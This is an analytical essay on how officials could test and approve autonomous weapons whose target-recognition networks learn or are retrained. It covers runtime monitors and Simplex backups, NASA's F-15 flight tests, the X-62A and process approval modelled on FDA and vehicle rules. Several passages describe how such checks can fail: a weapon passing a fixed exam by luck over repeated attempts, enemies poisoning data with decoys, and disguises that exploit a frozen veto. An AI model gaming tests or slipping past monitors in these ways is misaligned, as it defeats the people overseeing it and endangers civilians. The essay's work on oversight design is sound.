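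In principle, such a box could solve the problem of testing 1,500 versions. Suppose testers collected 3,000 new images after fixing the box, and the calculation showed that no version inside it could get any of them wrong. By the rule of three, every version in the box would then have an error rate below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, under conditions like those in the images. One set of trials would cover the whole fleet for as long as its weights stayed in the box. If some versions could make mistakes, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a more general formula, which adds

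$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2 \times 3000}} \approx 2.2\%$$

to the worst error rate that the calculation allows on the images.

But a weapon may not be able to learn much inside such a box. In one experiment, a small network learned to read some handwritten digits and then had to learn others without leaving its box. Its accuracy on the new digits was only 20%. When the researchers used sample images of those digits to shape the box, accuracy rose to 73% on average. Without samples, the best average was 39%, and results varied widely between runs. A military is unlikely to have samples of an enemy's new disguise before the enemy uses it.

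The calculated limits also get less precise as networks get deeper, so the early layers can end up almost frozen. On the larger models, the researchers retrained only the last layer, which is a linear classifier. Like an example library, that layer can separate only objects that the frozen layers already distinguish.

### A fixed exam before every update

Approvers could limit what a new version does on a fixed set of images instead of limiting its weights. They might require it to recognise at least 95% of 1,000 tanks and to mark none of 3,000 civilian vehicles as tanks. At 30 images a second, the test would take a little over two minutes, so a drone could run it before take-off.

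Such an exam works for a network of any depth and would catch most cases of forgetting, but it can't catch mistakes about objects it leaves out. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, warns that each update can erode safe behaviour in ways that stay hidden until something fails. It describes exhaustive retesting as impractical because these robots can meet too many different situations.

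A weapon that can retake the exam is also more likely to pass by luck. A version that wrongly marks 0.1% of civilian vehicles has about a 5% chance of marking none of the 3,000 in the exam. If the weapon proposes 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Approvers should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the weapon must never train on the exam images.

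The US Navy prototype that Goodman and colleagues described in 2023 includes an exam of this kind. Its monitor keeps a test set to detect forgetting, and if the system breaks a requirement, the monitor can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down. To prevent needless changes, new weights that have passed and been approved replace the old ones only if the old ones have failed a standard, or if the new ones are better and the operators have told the system to maximise performance.

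The prototype also checks whether incoming images resemble its training data. A separate network compresses and reconstructs each image, and a poor reconstruction suggests the image is unfamiliar. In the trials, a network trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees generally reconstructed digits less well the further they were rotated. When the digits rotated slowly, the monitor also raised an alarm about the versions that adapted slowly or not at all, because their confidence had dropped.

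These results are encouraging but limited. The adaptation results are averages of three runs on pictures of digits. Retraining helped on the slow stream and hardly helped on the fast one, but the fast stream moved by 10 degrees per step and the slow one is described as moving by 5 to 20, so the trials don't show what rate of change is too fast for retraining to work. The prototype's design also includes a part that predicts future performance and another that certifies the system for some time ahead. An approver would want both, but Goodman and colleagues left evaluating them for later.

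Much of the later work is argument rather than experiment. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that a safety argument written once can go out of date, and proposes combining proofs made during design with monitoring in use and structured updates. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends linking every safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. Reviewers could then see which claims an update puts in doubt, but there are no rules yet for carrying evidence over from one version to the next.

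*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of models that predict the results of a robot's actions, states that "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." It reports that direct evidence for automatic re-certification of such systems is still sparse.

### Runtime monitors and the Simplex design

A runtime monitor can ignore the weights altogether and check only what the weapon is about to do. Engineers often build it into a *Simplex* design, which has three parts:

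- an advanced controller, which may be a neural network and may learn
- a simple backup controller that engineers can verify thoroughly
- a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge

The monitor calculates many times a second whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe if the advanced controller's next command went ahead. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area, and the backup controller can turn it with a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The turn has a radius of $20^2/8 = 50$ metres. If switching controllers takes half a second, the drone covers another 10 metres first, so the monitor has to act at least 60 metres before the edge. This calculation doesn't depend on the network, so it holds for the approved version and for all 1,500 versions the fleet might produce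 in a month.

The monitor depends on an accurate position for the drone. If the enemy jams or fakes satellite signals, the monitor may miscalculate distances, so the drone needs a second way of navigating or a rule to stop attacking when its position is uncertain.

### The F-15 that learned in flight

NASA tested a learning flight controller that used a neural network in a heavily modified, piloted F-15. The controller was meant to help the pilot control a damaged aircraft. The second phase of test flights, in which the network learned during flight, ran from 2006 to 2008, according to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026). The software compared how the aircraft responded with how engineers wanted it to respond, and used the difference to adjust the network's weights up to 80 times a second.

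*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes the limits. The aircraft returned to its conventional control program if any of more than a dozen measurements left its permitted range. For example, the altitude had to stay between 15,000 and 35,000 feet.

These limits alone were not enough. In a simulation, the team made the network suddenly command the aircraft to pitch up as hard as possible. The monitor switched the network off at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g, which could have damaged it. The team then added a *floating limiter*, which acts on the network's command instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond.

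The limiter keeps a slowly moving window around the command and lets quick changes inside it pass freely. A command that keeps pushing in one direction reaches the edge of the window, where the limiter slows it down and signals the network to stop learning. If the push continues for another 0.10 to 0.25 seconds, the conventional program takes over. With the limiter on, the same fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g.

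NASA's way of testing this is a useful model for approving an envelope. The team could not test every set of weights the network might learn, so they simulated the worst command it could give, starting at half-second intervals throughout each manoeuvre. A 20-second manoeuvre therefore needed 40 runs. They generally did not fly a test if the simulated loads exceeded 80% of the design limit. The limiter was sometimes too strict and switched the network off almost as soon as it had started.

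Learning helped in one flight test and gave mixed results in another. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports a test in which engineers deliberately made the aircraft less stable. They measured its *phase margin*, which indicates how much extra delay a control system can tolerate before it starts to oscillate. At one setting, the margin was 17.4 degrees without learning and 46.3 degrees with it.

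However, the weights never settled, and every demanding manoeuvre changed them again. When the pilot repeated one manoeuvre, a weight reached its approved limit. Bosworth warned that if the drift continued, the controller could eventually shake the aircraft's structure.

In the other test, engineers simulated a jammed tail surface. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report that learning generally improved the pitch response but introduced a tendency to oscillate in roll. The pilots' ratings did not consistently improve, perhaps partly because the pilots had already learned to fly the damaged aircraft themselves. In 2009, NASA started a project to develop adaptive controllers that engineers could understand more easily and verify thoroughly.

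### The X-62A and other recent tests

The US Air Force's X-62A, a modified F-16, has fought mock dogfights against crewed F-16s under the control of machine-learning agents. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Even so, the agents were almost certainly frozen before take-off rather than learning as they flew.

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, explains that the teams tested their software in simulation, first by itself and then with real hardware, before any live flight. The Air Force Research Laboratory describes engineers switching the aircraft's algorithms in minutes, which allowed different tests within hours of each other. Both accounts fit people replacing one finished version with another, and neither mentions weights changing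 in the air. The same is true of Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, which covers a later campaign in which an agent made 27 intercepts over eight flights using a live infrared sensor.

The X-62A has also carried a runtime monitor, which gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller to avoid an abrupt switch. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that in September 2024 a human pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits, and the monitor completed all 14 test points. This is good evidence that a monitor can restrain a reckless controller in a fast jet, but the test used a human pilot rather than a neural network.

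Two other projects combined a monitor with a neural network that had already finished training. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) did so in a simulated X-62A. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) used real drones and enforced limits on their position and velocity.

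Of these aircraft, only the F-15 learned in flight. Its instruments measured how the aircraft responded to each command, so the network always had a reliable error signal to learn from. This gave it a big advantage over a weapon that learns to recognise targets, because a drone has no instrument to detect when it has mistaken a trailer for a tank.

### What aviation regulators allow

Civil aviation regulators face the same question about software that changes in use. The US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which changes as it operates. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, developers may retrain a learned system on data from real flights, but every new version must go through safety assurance.

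The FAA accepts that nobody can qualify each version of a learning system. Safety assurance would have to cover the learning itself, and the agency treats this as a research topic. It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

The agency also wants developers to gain experience with AI on low-risk aircraft first, such as small drones. That makes sense for civil drones, which carry no passengers and can do only limited damage. Small size doesn't make an armed drone low-risk, because it is designed to destroy things.

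European regulators have not set out a clear route either. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed general rules for trustworthy AI. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the agency's responses were still pending. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation. Developers can finish reinforcement learning before the aircraft flies, so guidance that covers it does not necessarily allow learning in flight.

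In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) calls for configuration control and asks how operators would detect worsening performance after deployment. The paper doesn't discuss systems that keep learning in operation.

### Altitude is a number, but a lawful target is not

The monitors on the F-15 and X-62A compared measurements with limits. A weapon's monitor could do the same for the weapon's area, flight time, speed and number of attacks. It couldn't check whether a target is lawful this way, because that depends on what the object is, how people are using it and who is nearby. A monitor that could assess all this would no longer be simple enough for engineers to verify.

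Even rules about place can depend on recognition. A drone can obey "stay above 100 metres" with an altimeter, but to obey "do not attack near civilians" it must first detect them. *CUBICS* (2026), on monitoring machine-learning components, points out that a system's situation may itself be uncertain. Most monitors also report only whether a system has broken a rule, not how likely it is to fail. The continuous checks that some lawyers want would face the same limits.

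The objection is stronger for some weapons than for others. The Harpy finds radars by their signals, so a monitor could restrict it to certain frequencies with a simple rule. The objection is much stronger for weapons that recognise vehicles with a camera, which are also the weapons that need to learn because of disguises.

One reply is that limits on place and number can contain the damage even if the model has learned a dangerous error. Suppose the drones come to treat every vehicle as a tank. In an area with 20 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, about 98% of their potential targets are civilian. If commanders restrict them to an area with 20 tanks and two civilian vehicles, they can destroy at most two civilian vehicles, whatever the model has learned. This works well at sea or on an empty plain, but it depends on recent reconnaissance, and armies often have to fight where civilians live.

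### A frozen veto

The best reply is to apply the Simplex idea to target recognition itself. The drone could attack only objects that the learning model labelled as tanks, and a second, frozen model would veto any that it matched to a list of things the weapon must not attack, such as buses, ambulances and tractors. The frozen model would need to recognise only the things on that list, not a tank covered in tyres.

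Testers could measure the veto's error rate once and check its hash before every mission. Suppose it blocks attacks on 980 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles. Even if the learning model labelled everything a tank, only about 20 in 1,000 would get past the veto, and this ceiling would apply to every version the fleet produced. If the learning model mistook 40 in 1,000 for tanks and the two models' errors were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 would get through. In practice, both models would probably have trained on similar pictures and would tend to make the same mistakes, so the true figure would be higher.

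A ceiling of 20 in 1,000 is still worse than the three in 1,000 civilian vehicles that the drone in the earlier example marked at its stricter threshold. To guarantee that learning never pushed the rate above three in 1,000, the veto alone would have to keep 997 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles from being marked. An enemy could also exploit the veto by disguising its tanks as buses.

The veto is weakest for civilian objects that were not in the frozen model's training data, such as a trailer loaded with tyres. The designers could make it block attacks on anything unfamiliar, perhaps by checking how well a network can reconstruct the image, as Goodman and colleagues did. But a tank covered in tyres is also unfamiliar, so a veto that strict would protect the tank as well. Loosening the veto enough to allow an attack on the tank might also allow one on the trailer. To tell the two apart, the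 weapon needs new information, such as an operator's check before it fires or pictures of both that a person has labelled.

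## Can the updating process be approved instead of each version?

Once people have labelled pictures of disguised tanks and of trailers loaded with tyres, developers at a depot can retrain the model on both. Much of the remaining delay comes from testing and approval. Under *process approval*, officials approve how a team makes, tests and releases updates, and the team can then release new versions without asking each time. This suits central retraining, and every weapon still runs a fixed version with a known hash. Process approval is little help for a weapon that learns by itself, and it gives a lot of power to whoever runs the tests.

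### What officials would approve

In 2022, while the Pentagon was revising Directive 3000.09, Gregory Allen of CSIS proposed approving the updating process instead of each version. He worried that requiring every retrained model to go through senior review again could make an already formidable barrier insurmountable. He wrote that no part of the Department of Defense had yet tried to take a weapon through the review.

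Allen wanted the reviewers to judge how developers would produce new training data and how they would test whether an update was reliable enough. The reviewers would also list the new features that would require another senior review. An update that followed the approved methods and added none of those features would not need one.

He described the idea in a single paragraph and left most of the practical choices open. The 2023 directive partly implements it by naming five features that can trigger a new review. But the directive applies the same general list to every weapon and has no procedure for approving a team's data and tests in advance. The update the White House ordered in June 2026 would be an obvious place to add such a procedure.

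For the drone that attacks tanks, the approval might look like this (the limits are invented):

| Part of the process | What officials approve in advance |
|---|---|
| Data | Recordings from the theatre, with at most a tenth of the new pictures from any one place. Two people label each vehicle separately. |
| Training | The same network design, with old pictures making up at least a quarter of the mix |
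| Tests | On 10,000 pictures of farm vehicles, the new version may mark at most 15 as tanks. It must still recognise 95% of undisguised tanks. |
| Triggers for a new senior review | A new class of target, a new theatre, a different sensor or network design, or any change to the tests |

The limit on pictures from one place makes it harder for an enemy to poison the data with a single field of decoys.

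### One update, from footage to hash

Suppose the drones are running version 4.2 when the enemy starts to cover its tanks with tyres.

1. Reconnaissance shows tanks in a wood that the drones flew over without reacting. The unit sends the drones' recordings to the depot.
2. Two people label the recordings separately and leave out the objects they disagree about. They end up with 400 pictures of disguised tanks and 300 of trailers and rubbish heaps with tyres. Testers lock a third of each away. All the pictures of any one tank go to the same side, so that a new version can't pass by remembering it.
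3. Developers retrain the model on the rest, mixed with old pictures, and produce version 4.3.
4. A separate team tests it. Version 4.3 recognises 85% of the disguised tanks, compared with 30% before, but it marks 50 of the 10,000 farm vehicles as tanks. The limit is 15, so the testers reject it.
5. The developers collect more pictures of loaded trailers and train version 4.4. It recognises 80% of the disguised tanks and marks 11 farm vehicles. It also passes the older tests and a flight on the range.
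6. An official from outside the development team compares version 4.4 with the list of triggers and finds none. A lawyer in the theatre checks the results, because US policy requires a legal review of every modified weapon, as the Lieber Institute article explains.
7. The release officer signs the hash of version 4.4. Five drones fly with it for a day before the other 45 receive it, and the depot keeps version 4.2 in case something goes wrong.

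The hash check before each mission is unchanged. The only significant difference from an ordinary fixed-version approval is that an officer at the depot signs the new hash instead of the three senior officials.

If the developers had also trained version 4.4 to attack military lorries, the official in step 6 would have found a new class of target. The update would have gone back to the Pentagon regardless of its test results.

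### Lung scans, cars and the EU AI Act

Civilian regulators already approve some updates this way. In the United States, a company that applies to sell a medical device with AI can include a *predetermined change control plan*, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews together with the device. The FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

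Vehicle regulators go further and certify a manufacturer's whole system for managing updates. UN Regulation No. 156 (2021) makes this certificate a condition for approving a new vehicle type with updatable software. Allen probably had something like this in mind when he compared his proposal to the car industry's rules.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a substantial modification. It makes an exception for changes that the provider defined and documented during the original assessment, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act doesn't cover AI that is exclusively for military use, so it can only serve as a model for rules on weapons.

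| Rule | Changes allowed without fresh approval | Changes that need fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Those in the plan, if the company follows the plan's methods | Anything outside the plan, including a new intended use |
| UN Regulation 156 | Updates that leave the vehicle within its existing approvals | Updates that affect what the authorities approved |
| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Those that the provider defined at the original assessment | Any other substantial modification |

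The vehicle regulation is the most useful of the three for drafting weapons rules. It counts a change of configuration parameters as a software update, so lowering a drone's threshold would go through the same process as retraining. For each update, the manufacturer must consider whether its old test results still cover the modified vehicle, and it must keep a register of software versions with their hashes or similar check values. After a failed wireless update, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state, which for most weapons would mean not attacking.

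Manufacturers also have a published standard to work from. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the closest match to the regulation in *Cyber Security and Software Updating*.

### What use has shown

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. Its developers retrained a locked model under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without it whom the software correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. Before release, the developers also had to show that the new version was not meaningfully worse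 than the old one for subgroups of patients.

This is close to the procedure in the tyres example, and it shows that the procedure can work when nobody is trying to fool the model.

Most machine-learning medical devices are still authorised without an update plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. More than half of those 28 were in radiology, where software mostly interprets images, much as a target recogniser does.

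One reason may be that a plan covers only changes that the company can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on a proposal to add such plans to EU medical law, notes that developers of innovative AI devices often can't foresee how their devices will change. It also reports that companies often sell a model that never changes because of the cost of having updates reassessed.

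Future changes are even harder to predict for weapons, because an enemy deliberately chooses disguises that nobody has prepared for. Officials can get around this by approving a category, such as "new camouflage on vehicle types already approved", without knowing that the next example will be tyres. The EU's AI Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define its future changes, so it leaves open how broad such a category may be.

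### Could the weapon run the process itself?

The medical rules suggest that process approval might cover on-platform learning too. The FDA's plans can include changes that software makes automatically, which the National Law Review equates with "continuous learning". Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the changes may be the same on every device or differ from place to place. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act was written to account for systems that keep learning after they are sold.

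A regulator that accepts automatic changes in principle still needs a method for testing each one, which requires knowing whether the software was right. Hospitals often learn this later from a biopsy or the course of the disease, but a drone that flew past a disguised tank usually receives no later evidence of the mistake.

The weapon would also have no second person to check its labels, and it could test itself only on pictures loaded before it left, which can't include a disguise nobody had seen. Allen's text describes developers supplying new training data, so he was evidently thinking of retraining by people. The UN regulation likewise defines an update as a "package" used to upgrade software, which fits poorly with weights that change a little at a time.

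There are two ways to extend the approval process. In the first, the weapon trains on board and sends its new weights to the depot, where testers run them on their own pictures. The weapon activates the weights only after it receives a signature. Officials could approve this quite easily, since every version in use would still have a signed hash. It might also save time, because a small model's weights are a much smaller file to send than hours of video. But it needs a two-way radio link, so it doesn't help a submarine that has to stay silent or a drone under heavy jamming, the cases that gave the best reasons for learning on the platform.

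In the other, officials approve an automatic test that runs on the weapon, and any version that passes takes effect immediately. This works without a link. But it is an adaptation envelope under another name, so it provides no new evidence about what the weapon has learned and has the same blind spot for objects that the test leaves out.

### Reviewers who start early

Process approval reduces the number of senior reviews, but the first review and any later one set off by a trigger can still take a long time. Wood and Hamilton argued in September 2026 that the United States and other NATO countries could shorten these reviews by conducting them while a weapon is still in development. Militaries would place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could consult them at any time.

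They argue that if review starts late, the company may have built the next few versions on top of the one under review by the time reviewers finish with it. If the reviewers find a fault, the company has to rework all of them. In the tyres example, an adviser who knew the area might have asked in step 2 whether the pictures included enough loaded trailers, and the depot might never have wasted time on version 4.3.

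Wood and Hamilton also point out that the legal review, the senior review and the military's tests all use the same underlying evidence, so collecting it early helps with all three. They doubt that reducing bureaucracy would help as much, because small changes to a dataset can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to work out, and somebody would still have to test for them.

They call their proposal "no silver bullet", which seems fair. Advisers who give input only at the company's discretion can't stop a bad update, and a company in a hurry may not consult them. People who work inside a company for years may also come to share its view of its product. That does little harm as long as they only advise, but someone else should sign the release.

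### The Pentagon's rules for fast releases

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, has meanwhile told its software teams to release more often. Its Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. It directs officials to treat software as "never done" and to delegate decisions "to the lowest practical level".

The instruction almost certainly covers weapons, because it applies to "all software throughout its lifecycle" and its procedures extend to embedded systems (computers built into other equipment). It exempts software that the Pentagon funds as research or prototypes, such as the software in a laboratory's experimental drone, until that software enters acquisition or operational use.

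The instruction doesn't replace the senior review, however. It contains no exemption from Directive 3000.09 and doesn't list the directive among its references. If an update takes an autonomous weapon outside its approval, a team with authority to release the update under the instruction can therefore still need three signatures under the directive. Neither document explains how the two apply together.

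Parts of the instruction resemble Allen's proposal. Teams must set measurable benchmarks for each AI capability, verify them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. They must also produce a verifiable history of how they built each piece of software. A human must review and approve any AI-written change to a safety-critical function. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) highlights this rule and the statement that developers remain "fully accountable" for such code.

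But the instruction has no list of changes that would require senior officials to review a weapon again, and it was written for payroll systems as much as for drones. It asks teams to treat tests as "continuous activities, not final gates". That is sensible for most software, because a team can quickly correct a bad release. A weapon needs a final gate, and the requirement to verify AI benchmarks before deployment at least provides one.

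The instruction also makes the *software acquisition pathway*, a set of purchasing rules for frequent releases, the preferred way to buy software. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, question whether existing pathways can keep up with AI systems, which depend on changing data and models.

### Weekly and daily releases

Every release is another chance for a bad version to get through. The expected number of bad releases in a year is

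$$B = N \times b \times m,$$

where $N$ is the number of updates, $b$ is the share of updates that are bad, and $m$ is the share of bad updates that the release test misses. Suppose 5% of updates are bad and the test misses 10% of those.

| Updates | Bad releases a year | Chance of at least one in a year | Share the test may miss to keep bad releases at 0.26 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly (52) | 0.26 | 23% | 10% |
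| Daily (365) | 1.8 | 84% | 1.4% |

A depot that moves from weekly to daily updates therefore needs a test that misses only a seventh as many bad versions.

This takes less extra testing than it might seem. Suppose a test rejects any version that marks even one civilian vehicle as a tank, and a bad version makes this mistake once in 1,000 vehicles. With 2,300 pictures, the test misses 10% of bad versions. With 4,250, less than twice as many, it misses 1.4%. But the stricter test also rejects more good versions. If a good version makes the mistake once in 10,000 vehicles, the share of good versions rejected rises from 21% to 35%, and each rejection delays the response to the enemy's disguise.

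Testing with more pictures doesn't reveal errors on objects that the test leaves out. If one bad update in 20 fails only on such objects, the test will miss at least 5% of bad updates. Daily updating would then produce at least 0.9 bad releases a year, however many pictures the testers used.

Counting bad releases can overstate the risk of daily updating because it ignores how long each one stays in use. If each update removes the fault in the one before it, a bad weekly release stays in use for seven days and a bad daily release for one, so both schedules give about 1.8 days a year with a bad version in the field. But each version usually starts from the weights and data of the last, so a fault may well remain until somebody notices it. If that takes ten days, daily updating gives about 18 such days a year and weekly updating 2.6. A depot that wants to release every day should therefore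 work on finding faults after release as well as before it.

### Who really decides?

Critics can object that process approval leaves senior officials with authority in name only. Three of them sign once, and the head of the depot may then sign 365 versions a year. The depot head's staff choose the pictures, run the tests and decide whether a change matches one of the triggers. If the drones attack a farm, the senior officials can say that they approved the process but never saw version 4.4.

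The objection is serious, but it overstates how much control senior officials have now. They rely on test reports and don't inspect the weights themselves. The service that owns a weapon already decides whether a change is substantial, and the directive doesn't require it to record its reasons. Process approval would at least make the service write down the triggers for a new review and check each update against them. Several safeguards could also keep some authority with senior officials.

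**Audits.** Under the vehicle regulation, the authority can check at any time whether a manufacturer still follows its certified process, and can withdraw the certificate if it doesn't. Audits are better at finding careless habits than individual bad releases. If auditors re-examine five of a year's 52 weekly releases, chosen at random, they have about a 10% chance of picking a single bad release. But if the depot skipped the second person's labels in a quarter of its releases, the auditors would have a 78% chance of examining at least one of those.

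**Expiry dates.** A vehicle manufacturer's certificate lasts for at most three years. A depot that updated its drones daily would produce 1,095 versions in that time, so a weapon probably needs a much shorter period, perhaps six months. When the certificate expires, vehicles that are already approved stay approved. The same rule would make sense for weapons in wartime, because an expired certificate would then stop new updates without disarming the troops.

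Governments hesitate to rely on one another's judgement of a process, even for cars. At a UN session documented by GlobalAutoRegs, several delegations opposed automatic recognition of other countries' certificates, though industry representatives thought recognition could sometimes be useful. In May 2026, UN experts were still reviewing proposals on issuing certificates and on how long approvals remain valid, according to another GlobalAutoRegs page. Allies that share a drone could face harder arguments over which country's depot may update it.

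The people who decide whether a version passes shouldn't answer to the person who wants it released, and they need test pictures that the developers have never seen. The Pentagon's instruction embeds testing within each software project, but it requires evaluators to judge development and operational goals separately and government testers to run periodic independent tests of resistance to cyberattack. Those cyberattack tests wouldn't reveal that a drone mistakes trailers for tanks, so an autonomous weapon also needs equally independent tests of what it recognises.

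**Limits on cumulative change.** Suppose the rules let each weekly version mark one more farm vehicle per 10,000 than the last. A drone that started at 10 could reach 62 after a year, even though every update passed. The testers therefore have to compare each version with the one senior officials originally approved, as well as with the previous one. With a fixed ceiling of 15, the drone's sixth update would fail. Fibresolve's developers had to make both comparisons, and the FDA also expects companies to assess the combined effect of their planned changes, according to Ballard Spahr.

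The ceiling helps only if the depot can't raise it. When people are dying because of a new disguise and version 4.3 finds more tanks than version 4.4, a commander will ask why 50 farm vehicles in 10,000 is too many. He may have a good argument, but it concerns how much danger to civilians is acceptable, which is for the senior review to decide. The list of triggers therefore has to include any change to the tests.
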